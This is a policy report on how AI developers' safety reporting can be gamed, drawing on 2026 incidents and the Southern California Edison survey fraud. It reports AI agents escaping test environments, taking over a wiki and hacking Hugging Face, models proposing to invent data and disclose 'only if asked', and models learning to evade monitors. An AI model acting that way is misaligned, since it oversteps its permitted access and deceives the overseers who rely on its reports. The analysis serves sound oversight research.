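# How safety incentives for AI developers are gamed through reporting, and how to design against it

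## How safety metrics become incentives and how reports can mislead

A safety incentive scheme ties money, permission or reputation to a safety metric, a number meant to represent how safe a firm or system is. For example, a regulator might fine a company whose accident count passes a certain level, or an insurer might charge less to a company whose products do well in tests. This report concerns AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train large models and run them as agents that carry out long tasks on computers with little or no human supervision. Agents sometimes do things that nobody authorised, and the developer usually holds the only full record of what happened. The metric that would determine a reward or permit therefore tends to come from the developer, which gains the most from a good result.

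In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had taken about 20 edits in the previous decade. They had found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which OpenAI's agents had been using as a message board. The company acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The evolutionary biologist Hochberg notes in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. A ranking of developers at the end of August, based on the incidents they had made public, would have missed this episode.

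That count did not affect any bonus, but others have. The California Public Utilities Commission, or CPUC (2008), found that the utility Southern California Edison had collected rewards for seven years based on false customer satisfaction and safety data.

### Who pays, who acts and who reports

Every safety incentive scheme has a payer, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, who sets the reward or penalty. It also has an actor, whose work makes the product safe or unsafe, and a reporter, who produces the number. (Economists call the payer the principal and the actor the agent, which can be confusing when AI agents are also involved.) In a restaurant inspection, the cook is the actor and the inspector is the reporter. In AI, one company usually fills both roles. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of that year's AI incidents, points out that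 the organisation operating an AI agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing of disclosure.

Suppose the payer sets a target of 50 incidents a quarter and penalizes developers that exceed it, and one developer is on track for 60. The developer can improve safety, for instance by closing the hole in its test environment that agents have been using to reach the internet. It can game the metric, which means improving the number without improving the safety it is meant to measure, while everything it reports stays true. For example, it could switch off monitoring on its riskiest runs. Or it can misreport, giving outsiders a false picture of what it knows, through either falsification or selective reporting. Falsification is recording or submitting untrue data, such as reporting 45 incidents when the log has 60. Selective reporting is leaving out some of the incidents, such as by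 submitting 45 accurate accounts and omitting the other 15.

The distinction between falsification, selective reporting and gaming matters because each has to be detected differently. An auditor can catch falsification by comparing the form with the log. An auditor who checks only the cases the firm hands over will miss selective reporting, because those cases are all accurate. Gaming may involve no false statements, so someone has to judge how hard the firm was looking for problems.

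### Reported incidents and real incidents

A simple equation ties these possibilities together:

**reported incidents = real incidents × detection rate × disclosure rate**

The detection rate is the share of real incidents that the firm notices, and the disclosure rate is the share of noticed incidents that it reports. The equation holds by definition as long as every report describes a real incident. It can fail if the firm falsifies reports, because the firm can then submit any number.

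A developer can look safer than another of similar size because it detects a smaller share of its incidents, even if both report every incident they detect. For example, if Developer A has 100 incidents and detects 60% of them, it reports 60. If Developer B has 200 and detects 20%, it reports 40. B looks a third safer than A despite having twice as many incidents.

Now suppose a payer offers A a reward for halving its figure. A has at least three ways to earn it.

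| What developer A does | Real incidents | Detection rate | Disclosure rate | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 100 | 60% | 100% | 60 |
| Halves its incidents | 50 | 60% | 100% | 30 |
| Looks half as hard | 100 | 30% | 100% | 30 |
| Discloses half of what it finds | 100 | 60% | 50% | 30 |

The payer wants only the first of these but cannot tell from the figure which of the three produced it. The first is also likely to be the most expensive, because preventing incidents takes engineering work and may delay a product, whereas cutting back on monitoring saves money. Worse, the reported figure can rise when a firm has fewer incidents but detects more of them. If A cuts its incidents from 100 to 80 and raises its detection rate from 60% to 90% in the same year, its reported incidents rise from 60 to 72.

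Few measurements of detection rates exist, but the incidents of 2026 produced some, which Lemieux and Abouzeid collect. In the training runs behind two of OpenAI's disclosed cases, the company's monitors (systems, often AI models themselves, that inspect an agent's actions or reasoning for misconduct) covered 20% of samples. If misconduct is spread evenly across samples, a monitor with that coverage can catch at most a fifth of it. However, if a behaviour occurs in ten separate samples, there is about an 89% chance that the monitor covers at least one of them. Partial monitoring is therefore a decent way to find out what kinds of misconduct occur, but it is poor for counting them. One of the two OpenAI cases took six weeks to come to light. When Anthropic searched its records for cases where its models had reached real systems during security tests, it found three incidents on the first scan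 and a fourth later, so the first scan detected at most 75% of them. And when agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, the company's first automated scan found a quarter of the secrets that a more careful reconstruction later recovered.

These firms had strong reasons to look, and the rates were still low. Medicine has had longer to study the problem and does no better. Hochberg cites a 2000 review that estimated 50–96% of adverse events went unreported, so the true number could be anywhere from 2 to 25 times the reported one. With that much underreporting, a payer who sees reports fall by half learns very little about whether the events themselves became less common.

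The disclosure rate depends more directly on what the developer chooses to report. Eleven days after acknowledging the wiki episode, OpenAI published a voluntary procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee may flag a suspected case for review by the company's safety and alignment teams. Cases ready for disclosure go public within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complicated cases involving third parties take longer. An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. This is a real commitment, and more than the company had before, but everyone who decides whether an incident counts works for OpenAI.

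Legal exposure can lower the disclosure rate even when no bonus is involved. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, warns that firms worried about liability sometimes favour lawyers over safety engineers and hide forensic findings that might be evidence of negligence. There is evidence of this in cyber insurance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) asks that whoever runs an incident reporting system have the means and incentive to address underreporting. It expects such systems to work better when reporters share an interest in having the risk reported, or when the systems offer safe harbours or other incentives.

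An outsider can't fix the count by collecting more reports, either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) brings together 487 public disclosures of AI agent failures and vulnerabilities, with duplicates removed and a source for each. It has no figures for how many agents were running or how many tasks they did, and it states that nobody can derive failure rates from it. A payer who ranked developers by how few entries they had there would reward them for disclosing less. OpenAI similarly warns that its own reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs".

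The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests in late July 2026 and wrote up the results itself. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35 runs. The institute had switched off some of the safeguards in the versions customers use, so the counts do not measure behaviour in ordinary use. But the institute reported the number of runs alongside the number of actions, and neither developer decided what the counts included.

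Much the same reasoning applies to test scores, because a flaw shows up in the score only if a test provokes it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let staff use a model trained for long tasks, then paused access because it saw failures that its existing pre-release tests had missed, however good the scores looked. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses fixed tests alongside monitoring and adversarial auditing, and explains where each falls short.

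### Why paying for a metric weakens it

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart's own wording, as quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, was the narrower claim that a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it to control what people do. Steele (1999), in *WHAT IS GOODHART'S LAW?*, adds that the regularity may be genuine but depends on the institutions in place while the data were accumulating.

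For incident reports, the regularity is the ratio of reported to real incidents, which equals the detection rate multiplied by the disclosure rate. While the reports have little consequence for the firm, that ratio may hold fairly steady, and a fall in reports probably reflects a fall in incidents. Once a payer rewards low counts, the firm has a reason to lower the ratio, so we can no longer infer fewer incidents from fewer reports. This is a problem with particular uses of a metric. *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that Goodhart, given his job, can hardly have meant that targets in general are a bad idea.

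The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard answer to how strongly a payer should reward an imperfect metric. In their model, a worker has two tasks, and the payer can measure the results of only one. The more attention the worker gives to one task, the harder it is to attend to the other. A teacher, for example, has to teach basic skills, which exams measure, as well as curiosity and clear thinking, which exams mostly don't measure. Paying teachers by exam results leads them to spend more of their time on what the exam tests.

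In the most extreme version of the result, an owner hires a builder to renovate a house and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how carefully it is done. The builder is assumed to do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and not to mind how that work is divided between speed and care. A house renovated with no care at all is assumed to be worth nothing to the owner. If the owner adds a bonus for punctuality, only speed earns the builder extra money, so the builder puts every hour into speed and the job becomes worthless to the owner. The best contract in this case pays a flat fee with no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

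Usually one task does not crowd out the other so completely, and some bonus is worth paying. Leaving measurement error aside, the optimal rate in their model is

**bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)**

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the payer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ and C₂₂ describe how the worker's costs rise, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort drives out. Let both kinds of effort be worth 1. If the tasks do not interact, the bonus should be 1. If each unit of measured effort drives out half a unit of the other, it should be 0.5. If the unmeasured task is also three times as valuable, the formula gives −0.5, and the payer would do better to discourage the measured task. The ratio can be negative too: where measured work makes the unmeasured work easier, a stronger bonus is right.

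A developer paid for a low incident count has a worse incentive than the teacher. Its unmeasured task is searching for incidents, which is unpaid and loses the firm money whenever it finds one, because each incident raises the count. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider people who manipulate the measure itself, and conclude that the payer should then weigh the resulting waste against the honest effort the bonus encourages. They mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils test answers in 1989 to improve a performance rating. The scores correctly recorded what the pupils had written, so an audit of the marking would have found no errors.

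None of this proves that flat payment is best for AI developers. The builder's case depends on a worker who does a useful amount of careful work without a bonus, which probably doesn't fully describe companies racing each other to release models. OpenAI did pause training after the July break-in at Hugging Face, and postponed its largest planned training run at a cost it called significant. But as Hochberg observes, that restraint was voluntary and followed a public breach. A more practical lesson is to keep the reward for low incident counts weak and strengthen the incentive to look for incidents. To do that, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones in different jobs, so that the people who look for incidents don't lose pay when they find them.

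### The same problem inside the company

A developer that reports to outsiders also receives reports from its own AI agents. Training rewards an agent for results that score well, so the developer provides the reward, and the agent both does the work and reports on it. The distinctions drawn above apply here with little change. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, instances of the model wrote instructions for concealing mistakes into the summaries they used to continue their work. One summary proposed inventing missing historical data, which is falsification, and being "transparent only if asked", which is selective reporting. OpenAI hypothesizes that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards. Another model couldn't obtain some earnings figures, so it supplied nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart.

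The detection rate connects the two levels, because what a company notices depends partly on what its agents conceal. Say a developer has 100 incidents and its monitor catches 60. The developer then starts penalising the model in training whenever the monitor catches something, and the next count is 30. Misconduct may have halved, or there may still be 100 incidents because the model has learned to behave in ways the monitor catches only 30% of the time. Hochberg shows, in a mathematical model of training, that either can happen and that a fall in the monitor's flags is not enough to tell which one did. In the second case, the company misleads the public even though it honestly reports every incident it caught.

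OpenAI reports that it leaves training rewards unchanged on the samples its misalignment monitors flag, to avoid teaching models to evade those monitors. A regulator or insurer who paid developers for a low number of flags would give them a reason to abandon that practice, which could make such evasion more likely.

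## Listing what AI developers report and what depends on it

As of December 2026, none of the main laws and agreements on AI safety pays or fines developers according to a safety score, such as a count of monitor flags. Southern California Edison, by contrast, collected rewards because its safety figures looked good. AI developers must publish certain documents or send them to an authority, which can fine them for failing to do so, for making false statements or for breaking rules they wrote themselves. California does not fine a developer for terrible test results that it reports truthfully.

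A developer can already gain from a flattering report, even though no government has offered a bonus for one. Its own rules may stop it from releasing a model with poor results, and customers, journalists and legislators read what it publishes.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's statement of which dangers it tests its models for, which results would worry it and what it would then do. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR found twelve companies with such documents. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, such as a model being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company must have in place before it releases a model that crosses one. Nine of the twelve set thresholds like this, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for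 halting development. Only seven say they intend to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, which matters because a half-hearted test of a dangerous ability makes the model look safer.

A system card reports the tests and findings for one model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which make a case for how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm. METR reviewed part of one in October 2026.

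California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) made frameworks and test summaries compulsory for the largest companies (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" ones, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can include all this in a system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years.

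No outsider has to check any of this before publication. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, but the law sets no minimum for outside testing. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

The decision that most often depends on these documents is whether to release a model, and the company makes that decision itself. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field needs strong safeguards before release. If the company finds that the model falls short of "High", it avoids that work. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that its older version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems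 lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher's critique, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes this remark and draws on a watchdog group's records of broken and weakened promises. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the nearest thing to a numerical safety target. In August 2025 it adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the limit didn't apply to a model for coding. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit, but readers cannot tell from that score whether xAI had made the model more honest in general or only on that test.

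Two other disputes were over whether a rule applied at all. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model "High" in cybersecurity, which critics argued should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Under that reading, a model can go without the safeguards because the company can't measure the ability. Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, raising its score on one reasoning test to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for the Gemini 3 Pro model. When asked for new risk evaluations, Google first pointed to those it had done on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said it had run further evaluations and found the update safe to launch. SB 53 wouldn't necessarily settle such a case, because it leaves each large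 developer to describe how it decides when a modified model needs a new report.

SB 53 also makes large developers liable for failing to follow their own frameworks. This makes their promises somewhat enforceable, but it also gives them a reason to promise little. Gallagher argues that Anthropic did this. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate compliance framework that defined levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed commitments stayed in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, Anthropic removed that policy's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

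Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has defended the law's light regulation, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher largely accepts this, but points out that listed companies don't write the accounting rules for their own audits. In the United States, an expert nonprofit writes them under a federal regulator. If an outside body wrote the safety standards, a developer could no longer lower its legal risk by promising less.

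### What the makers of AI agents publish

Most of these documents describe models, but many customers now use agents, which combine a model with tools, memory and permission to act. The AI Agent Index, a project led from Cambridge, measures how much agent developers disclose. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, published in February 2026, describes the project's method and results. The researchers chose 30 agents that were publicly available and easy to use, from developers with a market value above $1 billion. They looked for 45 facts about each agent, or 1,350 in all, in public information and correspondence with the developers. The data run through December 31, 2025.

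For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 they provided no data from third-party tests. Only four agents had system cards of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had published known security incidents or concerns for five agents. For browser agents, which also had the highest levels of autonomy, 64% of the safety-related facts were missing, compared with 43% for chat agents.

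These figures show how much developers publish, not how much they test. A company may have run careful tests without publishing the results. If someone paid developers according to the index, developers could also score well without careful testing, because an easy test would fill in a field as well as a hard one.

California's SB 53 probably won't close much of this gap, because its duties fall on whoever trained the model. Outside China, almost all the agents in the index run on a few models, chiefly GPT, Claude and Gemini. A company that only builds an agent on top of one of them would usually have nothing to file.

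### Incident reports in California and New York

California also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
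- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

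The first three categories require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report it under this definition. The legislature narrowed some categories this way while revising the bill, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Only the fourth category covers near misses, and the developer is the first to judge how much the risk has increased.

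A report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. It doesn't have to include how many agents were running or what share of their activity was monitored, so the reports can't be used to calculate rates. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public can't see them. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without the companies' names.

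The 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never notices one has no deadline. The law therefore gives developers a reason to raise the disclosure rate in the equation above, but not the detection rate. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which could help with detection. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

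New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a qualifying incident after identifying it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The contents of a report, as listed by the insurance publisher IRMI, are the same four items as in California. Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A regulator with such powers might be able to ask for monitoring coverage or numbers of runs without waiting for a new law.

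The fines are small in both states. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

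### The European Union and the White House Accord

The EU can impose much larger fines than California. Its AI Act binds companies that provide general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how signatories should meet their obligations. Signatories must assess systemic risks using measurable tiers, including at least one the model hasn't reached, and report security breaches and serious harm by set deadlines. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

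The power to evaluate a model may matter more than the fine, because it lets the Commission get a result that the developer didn't produce. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

In the United States, the federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. To put it into practice, the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027,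 so a company could choose its auditor before either side knows exactly what the auditor will have to check.

### The wiki incident as a test of the rules

OpenAI's agents used the German site DSEwiki as a message board, and the episode shows what these duties can miss. OpenAI seems to have noticed the activity and not told anyone outside the company. The break-in at Hugging Face was different. According to Hochberg, OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own agents only after Hugging Face had announced the attack, so it had failed to detect that incident.

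The timeline in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) begins on May 24, when the agents first managed to write to the wiki. Their activity peaked between June 16 and 22. Visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses appeared on June 21 and 22, and then the posting died out. The Hugging Face attack ran from July 9 to 13. On August 26, OpenAI published a full technical report on that attack, with no mention of the wiki. METR released the results of its own investigation the same day, but the period it covered began on June 26, four days after the posting died out. On August 31, OpenAI answered a letter from Congress, again without mentioning the wiki, although Mowshowitz thinks one of the letter's questions clearly covered such events. The researchers published their findings on September 4.

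Mowshowitz calls this a cover-up. The timeline alone doesn't prove intent, and there may have been an ordinary reason for starting the investigation on June 26. But the technical report fits the definition of selective reporting, even if every sentence in it was true. It attributed the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". A reader who knew that a large group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a public website weeks earlier would have had good reason to doubt the word "rare".

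The harm done by the silence is harder to judge. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers, doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki episode. However, OpenAI apparently knew about the episode in June, and the attack still happened in July. Disclosure would therefore have had to help through people outside OpenAI, for example if they had put pressure on the company or if other websites had taken precautions. Mowshowitz accepts that the wiki revealed no capabilities beyond those that later events showed.

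No reporting duty clearly applied. Nobody had died or been injured, so most of California's definition did not apply. Its fourth category might fit, since the agents were getting around restrictions during ordinary tasks, but OpenAI could reasonably have argued that posts on a nearly abandoned wiki did not demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The New York law was not yet in force. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code's deadlines don't cleanly cover the case either.

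OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident and accepted that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing them. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes the six reports OpenAI published later that month, which covered incidents that no law clearly required it to disclose. But under its new procedure OpenAI still decides what to disclose, a decision it got wrong in the wiki incident.

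Mowshowitz concludes that disclosure of rogue AI activity has to be mandatory. Hochberg proposes that developers report incidents to an independent body, along with their fixes and independent checks of whether those fixes worked. Either proposal would need a broader definition of a reportable incident than California's. One option is to require developers to report whenever an agent acts on someone else's system without permission, even if no one is hurt. An auditor could use network logs to check whether this had happened, which would be easier than checking a judgement about catastrophic risk.

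### Proposals to pay for safety

Several proposals would go beyond disclosure and reward developers for safety. Each would base the financial reward on different reported facts, so a company could game each one differently.

The simplest proposal would reward spending. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions where security requires them) and maintain a public safety framework. The group's main example of the problem is OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team in 2023 and disbanded the team less than a year later. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, adds that the team got only 1% to 2%.

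A tax authority can check spending against invoices and payrolls, which makes outright falsification risky, but deciding what counts as safety research is much harder. The proposal covers eight areas, including human-AI collaboration and data privacy, and ordinary product work could fit into several of them, so a company could earn the credit by relabelling work it was already doing. The credit also depends on spending more than the year before. A company that spends $200 million on safety and then $150 million gets nothing in the second year, while one that goes from $10 million to $11 million qualifies. High spending in one year therefore makes the next year's credit harder to get, which is a form of the ratchet effect.

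Arbel, a law professor, supports a similar research credit and compares it with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which led drug companies to work on rare diseases they had neglected. He takes the relabelling problem seriously, partly because scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capabilities. However, he argues that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. That may be true of elaborate schemes, but relabelling a project costs very little, so even a modest subsidy could make it worthwhile.

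Arbel's other proposals depend more on results. One is a tax credit, perhaps 10% of the price, for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate covering properties such as robustness to attack, resistance to deception, and safeguards against misuse. Another would give companies that demonstrate leadership in safety priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances, and access to government data. These could be powerful incentives because they affect sales. If a developer sold $5 billion of eligible services a year, a 10% credit would be worth $500 million to its customers. A $1 million fine for a misleading statement would do little to deter a developer from making one to get the certificate.

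Arbel also suggests a presidential medal for safety research and a public leaderboard, and argues that prestige is harder to game than a tax credit because a lab can't consistently fake the technical achievement. This seems too optimistic about leaderboards, because a company's position depends on which tests count and how many attempts it makes. Arbel's evidence from workplace safety has a similar weakness. Companies in a US government recognition programme have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages, but the gap could partly reflect that safer workplaces are more likely to apply and that employers keep their own injury records.

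Of these schemes, the research credit requires the government to trust the fewest safety results, but the government may end up paying for work that achieves nothing. The certificate and procurement schemes would pay for something closer to actual safety, but they need test results that the developer can't influence. Private certifiers and published safety ratings already grade developers, and they would have the same problem if more money depended on their grades.

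The table sets out the existing reports and the main proposals.

| Report | What the developer stands to gain or lose | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Its own permission to release a model; in California, up to $1 million per violation for breaking it | The developer writes the rules and can promise little |
| System card or risk report | Reputation and its own permission to release; a fine if it omits required summaries or misleads | The developer runs or commissions most of the tests |
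| California incident report | Up to $1 million for failing to report | Most categories require death or injury, and the clock starts only at discovery |
| New York incident report (from January 2027) | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The contents reveal nothing about monitoring or numbers of runs |
| Reports under the EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and access to the market | Deadlines for breaches and serious harm may not cover other misbehaviour |
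| Audits under the White House Accord | Reputation, since the commitments are voluntary | The auditors are due before the minimum standards |
| OpenAI's voluntary misalignment reports | Reputation | OpenAI decides which incidents to disclose |
| Spending claims for a research tax credit (proposed) | 25% of qualifying spending | The developer can relabel ordinary work as safety research |
| Safety certificate for customer credits or procurement (proposed) | Sales | Everything depends on who chooses and runs the tests |

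## Taking the choice of cases away from the reporting firm

An independent tester gives little protection if the firm under test decides which cases the tester sees. Staff at Southern California Edison manipulated the utility's customer satisfaction scores, largely by controlling which customers an outside survey company could call. Nobody accused the survey company of cheating. The fullest account is the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008), which draws on hundreds of staff interviews and Edison's own internal investigations.

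### How the satisfaction bonus worked

In the mid-1990s the CPUC decided that its usual way of regulating utilities, basing their prices on their costs, had become too complex. It added rewards and penalties for performance. Edison's scheme ran from 1997 through 2003, and parts of it covered customer satisfaction and employee injuries.

The survey company, Maritz Research, asked customers to rate Edison from 1 ("completely dissatisfied") to 5 ("completely satisfied"), or 5+ if they were "delighted". The metric was the percentage of answers that were 5 or 5+, averaged over four areas: planning of electrical connections, phone centres, local offices and field services, which included meter reading. The target was 64%. Scores within three points of it, a range known as the dead band, earned and cost nothing. Above the dead band, the rule was:

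**reward = $2 million × (average score − 67), up to $10 million a year**

A score of 68% therefore earned $2 million, and 72% or more earned the full $10 million. Penalties grew at the same rate below 61%. A score under 56% in any single area brought a penalty and cancelled the reward, and Edison also lost its reward if more than 10% of answers were 1s or 2s. (The CPUC raised the target for the last two years.)

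Under this formula, a 4 counted as a failure, although Maritz told customers that a 4 meant most of their needs had been met. Nearly every planner that Edison's investigators interviewed worried that satisfied customers would give a failing score without realising it.

### How staff manipulated an independent survey

Twice a month, Edison sent Maritz a database of randomly selected jobs. Maritz removed duplicates, customers it had surveyed in the past three months, and records with toll-free, incomplete or impossible phone numbers. It then called people from the remaining list, known as the sampling frame. Maritz controlled the questions and the calls, but Edison's employees had written the records.

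Meter readers had the simplest way to influence the list. Each carried a handheld device with a button to press after any "meaningful and memorable" conversation with a customer, whether pleasant or not. Maritz surveyed only customers for whom a reader had pressed the button. A reader visited 400 to 500 meters a day, spoke to a customer at about 5% of them, or 20 to 25 people, and could leave out an angry one by not pressing the button. The CPUC could not establish how often this happened, because there was no record of the conversations that readers left out. Edison accepted that the method was indefensible and offered to return the $2.4 million in rewards linked to meter reading.

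Planners, who designed electrical connections for new houses and other building work, entered customers' phone numbers in the job records. Edison's investigators found that some left the number blank, typed letters, scrambled the digits or swapped the last few. Others entered their own number, a relative's or one from a "5+ Customer List". One planning supervisor recalled a manager saying that if a 1 on the screen looked like a 7, it should be treated as a 7.

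The planners also knew which records Maritz would reject. Entering a toll-free number for an unhappy customer was enough to make Maritz's quality check remove that customer. Maritz could apply the check perfectly without noticing that it was being used to delete bad results.

Some of the manipulation needed no false data. A building project involves many people, and a planner could get a good answer by listing the real phone number of whoever seemed happiest. Planners said managers had told them they could list the person digging the ditches or laying the sprinklers.

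Staff also tried to influence the customers themselves, which Edison called "selling the survey". They handed out mugs, pens and golf balls with 5+ slogans. A management email advised planners to tell customers at the start and end of a project that anything below a 5 was "the same as a zero". A supervisor said a customer might hear about the survey up to eight times. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wider Scale of Faked Data Seen at Edison*, some supervisors hung banners reading "5+ is a must".

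Edison's defence of this practice had some basis. Some customers had told Maritz they were completely satisfied and then given a 4, and explaining the scale to them could have made the score more accurate. But planners were also asking for a particular answer, and some told customers that they would get into trouble for a low score. Even one of Edison's expert witnesses called it bad practice to tell customers that a low score would lead to a fine.

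The vice president in charge of the planners told Edison's lawyers that the planners had seen meter readers choosing their own respondents and thought the system unfair. If he was right, letting one group pick its cases made others more willing to cheat.

### Injuries that never reached the count

The injury metric had a more basic problem than tampering, because Edison had no complete list of injuries to begin with. The metric added first-aid cases, such as a cut that needs a bandage, to the more serious injuries that workplace safety law requires employers to record, and divided the total by hours worked. The first target was 13 cases per 200,000 hours, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year.

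Edison never set up a system to collect all its first-aid cases, as its general counsel admitted in Smith (2004), *California Utility Admits Lying about Safety Data to Win Bonuses*. The Edison manager who developed the metric testified that he had no clear definition of first aid in mind at the time. Edison's reported totals, which the CPUC reproduced, should have looked odd to anyone who read them:

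| Year | First-aid cases | Recordable injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 511 | 702 | 1,213 |
| 1998 | 320 | 684 | 1,004 |
| 1999 | 227 | 586 | 813 |
| 2000 | 174 | 457 | 631 |
| 2001 | 96 | 413 | 509 |
| 2002 | 72 | 299 | 371 |

The total fell by 69% in five years. But in every year Edison reported fewer minor injuries than serious ones, when there should have been many more. The CPUC's safety staff cited an old rule of thumb that there are about ten minor injuries for every serious one. By that rule, the 299 recordable injuries of 2002 would imply around 3,000 first-aid cases. Even a tenth of that would be about 300, and Edison reported 72. One power station, Mohave, had 185 first-aid cases that year that never reached the department doing the counting.

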